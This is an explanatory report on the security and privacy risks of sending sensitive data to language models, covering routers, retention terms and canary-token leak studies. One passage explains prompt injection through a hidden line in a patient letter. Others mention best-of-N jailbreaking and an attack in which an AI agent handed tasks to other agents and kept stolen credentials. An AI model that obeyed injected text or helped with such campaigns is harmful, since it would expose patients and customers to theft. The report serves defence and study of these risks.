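# Security risks of language models that process sensitive data in the cloud and on devices

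## Where sensitive data goes when a language model processes it

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and produces text that plausibly follows, such as an answer, a translation, a summary or code. Its developer first trains it on a very large amount of text. Running the trained model is called inference. The most capable models need racks of specialised processors that few organisations own, so most people use them over the internet, through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Smaller models can run on an office server or a laptop.

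People and organisations give language models medical letters, source code, passwords and whole mailboxes. Who can read, change or steal this data depends largely on whose machine the model runs on, which companies relay the request, what else the software gives the model as input, and what stays on disk afterwards.

A hospital clerk might paste a cardiologist's five-page letter into an AI assistant and ask for a summary for the patient's family doctor. The letter gives the patient's name, date of birth, address, diagnosis and medication, and mentions in passing that she takes antidepressants. The summary would appear a few seconds later.

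### From letter to summary

The prompt is everything the application sends to the model at one time. It includes the clerk's request, the letter and usually text that the application adds, such as instructions from its developer.

Software then cuts the prompt into tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and replaces each with a number. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that 200,000 tokens fill about 500 pages, so the letter is roughly 2,000 tokens. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts this loop, and the intermediate results it depends on, among the features that distinguish language models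 from earlier neural networks.

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including its own answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of a million tokens for a model the company released in September 2026. At the same rate, that is about 2,500 pages, enough to hold a patient's whole file. The window fills up as a conversation goes on, because each new question is normally sent with all the earlier turns. If the clerk asks three follow-up questions, the letter reaches the model four times.

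The clerk's own text is often only part of the input. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the request and copies them into the prompt before the model runs. It can match keywords, or it can match meaning using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that related texts get similar numbers. Microsoft builds an index of embeddings from an organisation's content and describes searches through billions of them. A passage can end up beside the letter even if the clerk has never opened the document it came from or doesn't know that the document exists.

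A model's output can also trigger actions. In a tool call, the model produces a short structured text, such as a request to look up the patient's next appointment, and the program around it performs the lookup and adds the result to the context. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the program gives the model a list of tools, runs the calls the model returns, feeds in the results and calls the model again. A model that can act through tools is called an agent. The tools have whatever permissions their owner gave them. On a programmer's machine, these can include running commands and installing software; at the hospital, they might include sending e-mail.

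The server streams the answer, sending each piece of text as soon as the model produces it, so summaries appear on the screen a few words at a time. Encryption hides the contents of those pieces from the hospital's internet provider, but not necessarily their sizes or timing.

All this would waste a great deal of computation without the key-value cache. For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer computes a third list, the query *q*, compares it with the keys of the text so far, and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best:

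attention(*q*) = softmax(*q* · *K*ᵀ / √*d*) · *V*

Here *K* and *V* are matrices of the keys and values, *d* is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the server keeps them in a cache. Writing a 300-token summary of a 2,000-token letter would require processing about 645,000 tokens if the server started afresh at every step, but only about 2,300 with the cache.

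Providers also keep these results between requests, mainly because doing so saves a lot of money, as *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?* (Clark, 2025) explains. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a later request can reuse the cache if it begins with exactly the same text, as the clerk's follow-up question would. For OpenAI's recent models, the shared text must be at least 1,024 tokens long, which the letter is, and the cache lasts at least 30 minutes by default. OpenAI stores the keys and values but not the tokens themselves. This offers limited protection, because someone who reads the cache may be able to work back to the original text. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies, describes a defence that scrambles the cache for this reason.

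### Five arrangements

The steps above are much the same wherever the model runs. The people who can watch them are not.

Suppose first that the clerk's application calls a large provider directly. The letter crosses the internet under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the padlock in a browser, and the provider's gateway decrypts it. The letter may not go straight to the model from there. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed evidence of how a request travelled, lists gateways, software that inserts default settings or policy text, and logging components among the parts that can stand between a customer and the model. The provider can read the letter throughout. It may also keep copies unless the hospital has zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and answers after processing. OpenAI names features that may store some data even under that arrangement.

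Many developers instead send their requests through a router, a service that forwards each request to one of many inference providers, often chosen by price. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that developers use routers to manage access keys, cut costs, switch to another model when one fails, and hide the differences between providers behind one address. The small company that sold the hospital a summarising tool, rather than the hospital itself, may have chosen to use a router.

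Xie and colleagues explain that a router ends the clerk's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the provider, so the entire request and answer exist in plain text inside the router. The router's operator can read both and could alter either, and the clerk cannot tell the provider's own reply from a substitute. The inference provider then reads the letter as well. Olejnik writes in *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk* that some smaller platforms may relay data through several services, in which case the hospital has no good way to know how many parties can read the letter.

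A workplace assistant draws on the organisation's own files. According to Microsoft, when the clerk types a request into Microsoft 365 Copilot, the software searches the e-mails, chats and documents that the clerk has permission to open and adds what it finds to the prompt. It then sends the prompt to a model and stores the exchange in the clerk's chat history. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* also lists meetings, customer accounts and the public web as sources. A request to summarise one letter can therefore also send the model a colleague's e-mail about the same patient.

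The model behind the assistant may belong to another company. Since January 2026, Anthropic has been a Microsoft subprocessor, a contractor that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft turns Anthropic's models on by default for most commercial customers, but off by default in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the countries of the European Free Trade Association. The same feature could therefore send data to different companies depending on the customer's location.

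The hospital can also download a model whose developer has published the weights (the numbers that training produced) and run it on its own server, so that no outside company takes part in inference. Olejnik calls local models a perfect match for data that a contract or law forbids anyone to send out. The hospital's own administrators can read the data, and so can other staff if the software separates its users badly. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, had twelve users in turn send prompts to one serving program and afterwards found text from eleven of them still in its memory. They also found a flaw in llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, that let one logged-in user restore another's saved conversation in all 200 trials.

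On the clerk's laptop, the letter does not have to cross a network. The largest of the four models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested has 14 billion weights and takes up about 9 gigabytes after quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save space. Olejnik writes that with a local model the data never leaves the device, which is right as long as the software around the model makes no outside connections. Olejnik's further claim that no third party can access the data is too strong. After a single answer, Ibrahim and colleagues recovered 13 or 14 plain-text copies of the prompt from the serving program's memory, and they found that desktop applications can keep prompts on disk in readable form. The attacker they have in mind is another program running under the same user account, such as a browser extension.

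When a clerk uses a language model to process a sensitive letter, both the clerk and malicious software on the clerk's computer can read the letter before the model does, whether the model runs in the cloud or on the device. Who else can read it after that depends on where the model runs.

| Arrangement | On the way to the model | While the model works | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call to a provider | No one, if the encryption holds | The provider, and the owner of the machines if the provider rents them without special hardware protection | The provider, for as long as it keeps logs or chat history |
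| Call through a router | The router's operator | The inference provider that the router picked | The router's operator and the inference provider, each under its own rules |
| Workplace assistant | The company that runs the assistant | That company, or a subprocessor whose model it uses | The clerk and the assistant's company, through the stored chat history |
| Hospital's own server | No one, if the hospital encrypts its internal traffic | The hospital's server administrators | Anyone who gains access to the server's memory or disk |
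| Clerk's laptop | No such step | Programs that can reach the serving program's memory | The same programs, and anyone who gets into the laptop |

### Attack surface, trust boundary and threat model

The attack surface of a system is all the points at which an attacker could read, alter or steal what the system handles. On a laptop, these are mainly the memory, the disk and the other programs. A workplace assistant adds the network, the search index, the chat history and every document the search can reach.

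A trust boundary is a line where data passes from one party's control to another's. Sending data through a router adds one more boundary than calling the provider directly, and that accounts for most of the router's added risk. Zhou and colleagues count five kinds of boundary in a commercial model service. Three are familiar from other cloud services: between the customer's software and the provider's interface, between customers who share the same processors, and between the provider and its own suppliers of data and code. The fourth separates the customer from the provider or any intermediary, since the customer hands over data and has only the other party's claims about which model ran and how many tokens it used. The fifth lies within the prompt, between the developer's instructions, the user's words and text from outside, and nothing in current models enforces it.

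A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they can reach, what they want, and which parts of the system the defender trusts. Claims about privacy mean little without one. Disk encryption protects the clerk's laptop from a thief who takes it while it is switched off, but not from a malicious browser extension while the clerk is logged in. Xie and colleagues assume a hostile router operator and an honest provider, so their design does not help the hospital if it distrusts the provider. Threat models also differ between research areas. Zhou and colleagues point out that work on encrypted inference assumes a curious provider, whereas work on prompt injection assumes a malicious outsider and a well-meaning user.

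*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, a threat as the harmful event that the weakness makes possible, and risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. The table above shows only exposure, which is one part of risk. For example, a large provider's engineers may be able to read the letter but never do so, while theft may be more likely from a neglected server in the hospital basement, even though far fewer people are authorised to read the letter there.

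### At rest, in transit and in use

Data at rest is stored on a disk or in a backup. Data in transit is crossing a network. Data in use is in the memory of a machine that is computing with it. Encryption protects data at rest and in transit well, as long as the attacker does not have the key. Inference, however, works on data in use, and ordinary inference requires that data to be unencrypted.

A server has to decrypt a patient's letter before a language model can summarize it. The model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, then computes everything else by multiplying and adding those lists. Good encryption turns the letter into digits that look random, so a model given the encrypted letter would produce a meaningless summary. Once the server decrypts the letter, whoever controls the server can read it. A provider can therefore truthfully advertise that it encrypts every disk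 and every connection while its machines still hold the patient's diagnosis in readable form.

Cryptographers can compute on data that stays hidden. Secure multi-party computation splits the work among several parties so that none of them learns the input, and homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The obstacle is speed. Zhou and colleagues report about five minutes per token for the first such system evaluated on a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. At that speed, the clerk's 300-token summary would take 25 hours. Later systems have improved parts of the method, but the survey still reports delays orders of magnitude longer than those of plain-text inference.

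A more practical route is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor-protected area meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's operator. The plain text still exists, but only inside the protected area. A hospital cannot use either method on its own. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues examined, every cryptographic or hardware mechanism that guards against the provider needs the provider's cooperation.

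### What differs from older cloud software

Cloud e-mail and payroll services also process unencrypted text in memory, so a hospital that trusts them has already accepted that exposure. Language models create other problems. The most fundamental is the difficulty of separating instructions from data.

A program can query a conventional SQL database with a parameterised query, which keeps the user's input separate from the command so that the database never executes it. A language model has no such separation. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that "there is only ever 'next token'". The model receives the clerk's request, the cardiologist's sentences and any line that someone has hidden in the letter in white type as one stream. If the hidden line tells the assistant to do something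 else with the patient's details, the model may comply. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection, and David C doubts that anyone will ever prevent it as thoroughly as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

Older software also tended to leave data where it was. The mail server and the records system each kept their own data and applied their own rules about who could open it. An assistant working with the clerk's permissions can bring a letter, a mailbox, a shared folder and a web page together in one context window, so that a stranger's text appears alongside a patient's diagnosis. Microsoft stresses that Copilot opens nothing that the user could not open. This does limit exposure, though perhaps less than it sounds, since few employees have ever looked through everything they can access, and a folder that somebody shared too widely years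 ago now turns up in answer to a question. The right remedy also depends on where the data is. As Natanzi and Tang observe, a rule about who may retrieve a document does not protect a password that a developer wrote into the assistant's instructions.

Summarising the letter does not by itself add anything about the patient to the model, because inference leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training does change the weights, so if a provider later trains on the clerk's conversations, or the hospital adapts its own model to old letters, the model may become able to reproduce passages from them for other people. Researchers call this memorisation. Nobody can find and delete one letter among billions of weights the way an administrator can delete a row from a database.

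Zhou and colleagues' survey sorts the resulting threats by the security goal at stake and the boundary the attacker crosses, while Natanzi and Tang's sorts them by eight stages, from data collection to maintenance. Security teams also use the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which the non-profit OWASP (2026) reissued in August. SC Media reports that prompt injection comes first on the list, sensitive information disclosure second, and excessive agency, meaning more permissions or autonomy than the task requires, third. The order depends a good deal on expert judgement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the list on incident counts alone.

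## What providers keep, and what zero data retention promises

A hospital that sends a patient's letter to a model provider cannot see what happens to it and has to rely on the provider's terms. Those terms can contain four promises that customers often confuse: that the provider will not train on the letter, will delete it after a set period, will store no copy, and will be unable to read it.

### Four promises

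If a provider keeps its promise not to train on the letter, the letter stays out of the model's weights, so the model cannot later reproduce it for strangers. The provider can still store the letter, let its staff read it or hand it to a court. OpenAI has not trained on API customers' data since March 2023 unless they opt in, but by default it logs their prompts and answers for up to 30 days.

Deletion after a set period limits how much a thief or a court could obtain on any one day. If the hospital summarises 100 letters a day and the provider deletes each after 30 days, the provider holds about 3,000 letters at any time. Promises to delete data tend to have exceptions for legal duties and safety investigations, and the hospital may never learn that one applied.

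Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider promises not to store the data it processes, so someone who breaks into its systems next month should find nothing from today. But automated filters still check the letter while the provider processes it, and anyone who controls the machines at that moment could copy it. The hospital can't check from outside whether the provider keeps its promise.

Only a technical barrier can stop a provider from reading the letter during processing. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI began testing a service with such a barrier with a small group of business customers in November 2026. The service, Private Inference, relies on trusted execution environments. Even a perfect version of it would not protect the letter on the clerk's own computer.

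### Current terms and their exceptions

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), when a ChatGPT Free, Plus or Pro user deletes a chat, it disappears from the account immediately and from the company's systems within 30 days, unless OpenAI has to keep it for legal or security reasons. Those users decide in their settings whether OpenAI may use their chats to improve its models. In ChatGPT Enterprise and the version for universities, the customer's administrators choose how long to keep conversations.

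OpenAI keeps two kinds of data from API customers. Abuse monitoring logs, which OpenAI uses to look for violations of its rules, can contain whole prompts and answers. Application state is whatever a feature must store to work, such as an uploaded file. Zero data retention (ZDR) keeps customer content out of the logs and stops OpenAI from storing application state for qualifying features. OpenAI must approve each customer before they can use ZDR.

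Many features do not qualify for ZDR. If the hospital's software uploads letters to OpenAI's file store, builds a search index from them there, or sends them in an overnight batch, OpenAI may keep the data until the hospital deletes it, even with ZDR switched on. Eligible features can still store some data temporarily. The key-value cache can stay on the processor's machine, encrypted, for up to 24 hours, and a background request stores response data on disk for about ten minutes. When the model calls an outside tool, the tool's operator applies its own retention policy to the data it receives.

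OpenAI checks images and files submitted anywhere in its API for child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report apparent cases. It keeps any flagged image for manual review, even for customers with ZDR. If the classifier wrongly flagged a hospital's clinical photograph of a child, a person at OpenAI could see it.

OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from particular customers' use of a model, after written notice, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI calls this arrangement Safety Retention.

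Companies, including Google, use "zero data retention" (ZDR) to mean different things. OpenRouter, which routes requests to model providers, states that since 18 October 2026 Google has required Safety Retention for its models on Vertex, Google's cloud platform for developers. Google keeps no prompts there by default but may keep flagged ones for up to 90 days. OpenRouter does not count this as strict ZDR. However, when a self-service customer turns on OpenRouter's ZDR setting, OpenRouter may still send requests to these Google services unless the customer changes other settings. Enterprise accounts exclude these services by default. OpenRouter also does not count holding prompts in an in-memory cache as retention.

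| Service | What the provider stores | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro (terms of 2025) | Deleted chats for up to 30 more days | Legal and security reasons |
| ChatGPT Enterprise (terms of 2025) | Chats for as long as the customer's administrators choose, then up to 30 days | Legal duties |
| OpenAI API, default | Abuse logs for up to 30 days; some features' data until the customer deletes it | Legal duties; prevention of harm |
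| OpenAI API with ZDR | No prompts or answers from eligible features, apart from short-lived technical copies | Flagged images; Safety Retention |
| Claude Fable and Mythos models, business default | Prompts and answers for at least 30 days | Longer for safety investigations and legal duties; none at Anthropic under some arrangements described below |
| Google models on Vertex | No prompts by default | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days |

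### The order to keep deleted chats

In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve its users' conversations, including chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other plaintiffs in a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI had asked for the order because the conversations might contain evidence.

The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without ZDR. At a hearing on 27 May, the court clarified that it did not include ChatGPT Enterprise. If a clerk on one of the covered plans deleted a chat about a patient in June 2025, the chat disappeared from her screen, but OpenAI kept it in a separate store that it says only a small legal and security team could open. OpenAI asked the magistrate judge to reconsider the order and appealed to the district judge.

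OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. In October the company said it would continue to hold a limited set of user data from April to September 2025 because the newspaper still demanded it. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. At that point it had not given the retained data to the plaintiffs or the court.

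OpenAI was a party to the case and wrote this account partly to argue its side, but it had little reason to exaggerate how many of its customers the order affected. Strictly speaking, it did not break its promise, since its terms had always made an exception for legal duties, but users who expected their data to be kept for 30 days had it kept for several months.

The preservation order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers or affect zero data retention (ZDR) customers. The court excluded Enterprise, though another court might not, and OpenAI had no stored ZDR conversations to preserve. A judge could perhaps order a provider to start recording ZDR traffic, but this order did not require that. On this evidence, ZDR protected customers from a court order much better than a deletion date did.

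### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Less than a year later, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that since 9 June 2026 the company has required 30 days' retention of prompts and answers for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards, and only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the rule to the 5.1 and 5.2 versions that followed.

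The rule applied whether a business bought the model from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, the retained data stayed with the cloud company. Consumer plans did not change, since Anthropic already kept those users' conversations. A business with ZDR could keep using older models without retention, but it had to turn retention on in any workspace where it wanted to use the new ones.

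Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the retained conversations. If automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic can also keep flagged material beyond the 30 days. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the limit at two years under Anthropic's general policy and objects to Anthropic's discretion over what to flag.

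Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to the same article. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on secret puzzles, also refused to run its verified tests on the model if that meant leaving the questions with Anthropic. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic had predicted that customers used to having nothing stored would dislike the rule, and that the company might lose business, especially if competitors did not adopt the same rule.

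### Does catching misuse require logs?

Anthropic's case for the rule runs roughly as follows:

1. Some serious misuse is visible only across many requests.
2. Finding it requires records of earlier requests.
3. Therefore somebody must keep those records.

There is good support for (1). In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one gets through. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios a slower example, in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another. A thief using stolen passwords or access keys can also make requests that look ordinary one at a time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation that Anthropic documented against roughly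 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. These examples show that such misuse exists, but not how common it is or how much of it a month of logs would catch.

Premise (2) is true in a weak sense. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing something. But it need not store everything, and to catch hundreds of near-identical requests, a provider might need only a counter and a short fingerprint of each one. Houze's example is harder, because a system that had stored only the label "harmless" for the first conversation would have nothing to connect to the second. A one-line summary might be enough, but a summary detailed enough to reveal an attack would often reveal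 a client's secret too.

The conclusion, (3), does not settle who should keep the records or for how long. Anthropic's original policy also assumed that the provider or its cloud partner should hold them and that 30 days is the right period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that the company argued only for storage over "a meaningful period of time" and never derived the 30-day figure. A patient attacker could also plan around any fixed period, since steps taken five weeks apart would never appear in the same 30-day log.

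### Moving the records to the customer

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026 and describes it in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). A ZDR customer keeps its prompts and answers in storage that it controls, and automated systems read related conversations together to look for patterns. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI learns only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can choose to show OpenAI the conversation.

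Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. The 30-day requirement stays, but the customer can hold the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Jon Turow of Anthropic told Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that Anthropic software run by the cloud service does occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. The customer then receives an alert with details of the transcripts concerned. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the data behind it. Help Net Security adds that on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and everything stays within its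 systems.

Both systems have since launched, at least partly. Anthropic released Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a public beta in late November, with support for Microsoft's platform still to come. In the meantime, it has let eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications. Anthropic describes this arrangement as temporary and may withdraw it. OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. OpenAI's API documentation now lists it as an option for ZDR customers.

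A provider can't find misuse across many requests unless someone keeps records, and OpenAI doesn't really claim otherwise. In its design, OpenAI accepts claims (1), (2) and (3) of the argument for logging and rejects only the further claim that the provider must hold the records. For the customer, "zero" now refers only to what OpenAI retains. A hospital that previously had no stored copy of its prompts anywhere has to set up an archive of them, protect it and staff the queue of alerts. Gogia similarly says that ZDR moves the forensic burden without removing it.

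This is still an improvement for many customers. A bank or hospital already guards many confidential records, its staff are cleared to read them, and it doesn't have to explain to clients why another company holds their data. A break-in at the provider would no longer expose every customer's archive at once. But a court can order the hospital to produce its archive just as it could order OpenAI to, and DeepLearning.AI's article notes that neither company had said whether a lawsuit against the provider could force disclosure of logs on a customer's servers.

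The same article points out that a provider's systems may be able to read data that its employees can't, a distinction I think matters more than the location of the disk. The scanning software has to decrypt the conversations to read them, so customers have to trust that it sends out nothing but an alert. When the article appeared in August, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

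OpenAI also offers a version called Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, which stores customer content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. OpenAI excludes this content from human review unless the law requires otherwise. This is not zero retention in the ordinary sense, and the legal exception suggests that a person could read the plain text in some circumstances. A customer who sees "Private Safety Processing" in a contract should check which version it is buying.

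Giving the evidence to customers may also make some misuse harder to catch. The arrangement works well for stolen credentials, since the customer is the victim and wants to know. But if the customer is malicious, it holds the transcripts while the provider sees only a category and a severity score. An attacker who spread a campaign over stolen accounts at several companies would leave part of the evidence in each company's storage, and nobody could read it all together unless the companies agreed to share it. The provider could still compare alerts, but only if each part looked suspicious enough to trigger one. Anthropic's original rule handled these cases better, but it required a large central store of customers' secrets.

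### When employees use their own accounts

All these terms apply to an account, so they protect the hospital's data only when staff use the account the hospital negotiated. Security teams call the use of unapproved AI tools at work "shadow AI", and it can happen without malice. A clerk who finds the official assistant slow may paste the cardiologist's letter into her personal ChatGPT account.

The letter then falls under consumer terms. It can stay in her chat history until she deletes it, OpenAI may train on it if her settings allow, and the hospital's administrators cannot see or remove it. Paying for a subscription does not change this. Axios reports that neither OpenAI's ZDR controls nor Private Safety Processing applies to Free, Plus, Go or Pro users. If she had pasted the letter in the summer of 2025, the preservation order would have covered it, even if the hospital had a ZDR agreement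 that kept its approved traffic outside the order.

Strict policies can push data into personal accounts. A company that refused Fable 5 because of the 30-day rule kept its official traffic out of Anthropic's logs, but its employees could still use the same model through a personal Claude account, where Anthropic routinely keeps conversations.

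## Routers, resellers and breached hosting companies

A provider's terms bind only the companies that agreed to them, and a request often passes through others. Suppose the hospital's summarising tool comes from a small software firm that buys access to models through a router. The tool sends the cardiologist's letter to the firm's server, which forwards it to the router. The router passes it to a low-priced reseller, and the reseller passes it to a hosting company whose processors run the model. The hospital has a contract only with the software firm. The four companies form an inference supply chain.

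All four companies decrypt the letter and can read it, and each has its own staff, logs and security mistakes. If each had a 2% chance of a break-in each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one break-in would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. The 2% is invented, but for any small probability, the risk with four companies is almost four times the risk with one.

### How price lengthens the chain

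Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* names OpenRouter and Vercel as examples of intermediaries that forward requests to the cheapest provider. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that some marketplaces give traffic to the lowest bidder. A company can win this traffic without owning any processors, as long as it buys inference for less than it charges. Its supplier may be another reseller, but the customer sees the same model name at a lower price.

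Some discounted access to language models is illicit. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes one of several services that researchers at Okta, an identity-security company, found advertised on criminal forums and messaging apps. Poison Claude pools accounts that carry free credit, such as a $100 bonus from Amazon's cloud, and charges 5 to 15% of the official price. A misconfigured status page showed 881 users. Every prompt passes through the operator's gateway, and Okta warns that the operator could leak or sell what it sees. A freelance programmer working on a hospital's records system might use such a service, even though the hospital itself is unlikely to.

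Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, mapped roughly 2,000 of the routes that requests take by studying nested error messages and image fetches. When the last server in a chain fails, each company that passes the error back may wrap it in another message, and the layers show which companies handled the request. A prompt can also contain the address of an image on the researchers' server, and any machine that fetches the image reveals its network address. Hundreds of the routes included a system that Dragos could not identify.

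### Testing the chain with planted secrets

A customer cannot inspect a stranger's servers but can send them a canary, a planted secret that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The canary can be a web address that appears nowhere else or a key to a monitored account. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, issues keys that let a program use a customer's account. A canary key is a real AWS key to an empty account, and the owner receives a record of each attempt to use it.

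Thieves can try such keys within seconds. On 3 September 2026, a machine in Brussels took a planted key from one of the decoy servers that ai.rud.is (2026) monitors. Ten seconds later it tried to use the key to run the smallest and cheapest of Amazon's Nova models, and Amazon refused the request. A thief has no use for that model's answers, but calling it is a cheap way to check that a key works. Sellers list stolen keys in bulk on Telegram channels and grey-market sites, which gives resellers another cheap source of access.

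Academic researchers have also put unique canary tokens on web pages to work out which scraper supplies text to which model (Seiden, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*).

HD Moore, chief research officer at Dragos, applied the method to prompts. He also created Metasploit, a well-known toolkit for testing whether systems can resist attack. Dragos published the results on 19 November 2026 in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). From July to November, Moore's team sent widely used AI services nearly two million prompts containing unique web addresses, login details, AWS keys and links to private code repositories. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises an Ars Technica report, says that each secret went into only one request to one provider.

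Because each request has its own key, any use of a key can be traced to a single request, and so to a time, a model and a provider. If Moore had sent the same key to ten hosts, any of them could have leaked it. A lucky guess is not a realistic explanation, since an address with 20 random letters, for instance, is one of about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities.

One leak still identifies only a route, which may include several companies. To narrow it down, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers. If someone uses the secrets sent through one reseller but never those sent through its competitors, suspicion falls on that reseller rather than on the model's host. Conversely, if requests through several unrelated providers all leak in the same way and all end at one company's servers, that company is the likely source.

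The method cannot show that a route is safe. It misses thieves who copy prompts but ignore the bait, and companies that quietly train models on the prompts, so the leaks Moore detected are a minimum. A visit to a planted address does not show the visitor's purpose, and often does not show whether the visitor was a person or a program. The experiment also cannot measure what share of ordinary customers' prompts leak, because Dragos chose the services and filled its prompts with what thieves look for. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* points out that the study does not show that all AI providers disclose their conversations.

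### Intruders at three hosting companies

The most serious leaks came from companies that run the models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that intruders stole data from three of them. The earliest break-in dates from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew they had been breached until Dragos told them. They were processing real customers' requests alongside the bait, so Dragos believes the intruders almost certainly copied those requests too. The press accounts do not give the number of hosts Dragos tested, so they show that such break-ins happen but not how common they are.

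In the largest case, the intruders took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including about 200 AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours. According to UA.News, they looked for files in Amazon's storage service and for passwords in two services where companies keep them, and they tried to turn on AI models. They also tried to add their own users, who could have kept access after the owner cancelled the stolen key. The planted keys appeared in tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's interface, on the order of a hundred per key, which suggests that scripts made most of the calls. On 1 November the same attacker added ARTEX, an AI-driven program for finding ways into systems.

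Two hundred keys from nearly two million prompts is about one key per 10,000 prompts, but this average is a poor measure of the danger because the thefts came in bursts. The intruder would very probably have stolen a letter that a hospital sent to that host during a burst, but could not have stolen one sent to a different host.

The host had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so Moore infers that the intruders were copying data as it entered the host's systems. If so, zero data retention (ZDR) would not have protected anyone, since it does not prevent copying during processing.

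### Resellers that read prompts in ordinary logs

Some prompts leaked without a break-in. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that multiple resellers on one inference marketplace could view and keep customers' prompts with standard logging functions, without exploiting a flaw or bypassing any of the marketplace's controls.

Companies routinely log requests to work out bills and find faults, and a reseller that opens its own log is using access that the marketplace gave it. That access does not entitle the reseller to try out a customer's password. Moore concluded from the comparison between resellers that some of them had logged prompts and passed data to people who later used the planted credentials. The comparison is good evidence about which reseller's route leaked, but weaker evidence about who was to blame, because a dishonest employee, a buyer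 of the logs and a thief inside the reseller's network would all produce the same pattern.

Cybernews does not say how many resellers were involved or how many were tested. *Your Agent Is Mine*, an April 2026 academic study by Hanzhi Liu and colleagues, gives clearer sample sizes for a related part of the market. It covered 28 paid and 400 free routers, according to ThreatCluster's *Malicious LLM Proxy Routers Compromise AI Security*. (ThreatCluster also calls 28 routers malicious, apparently mistaking the number of paid routers tested for the number found to be malicious.) VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* reports that 17 of the free routers, or about 4%, touched AWS canary keys they had intercepted. One router emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the researchers had planted.

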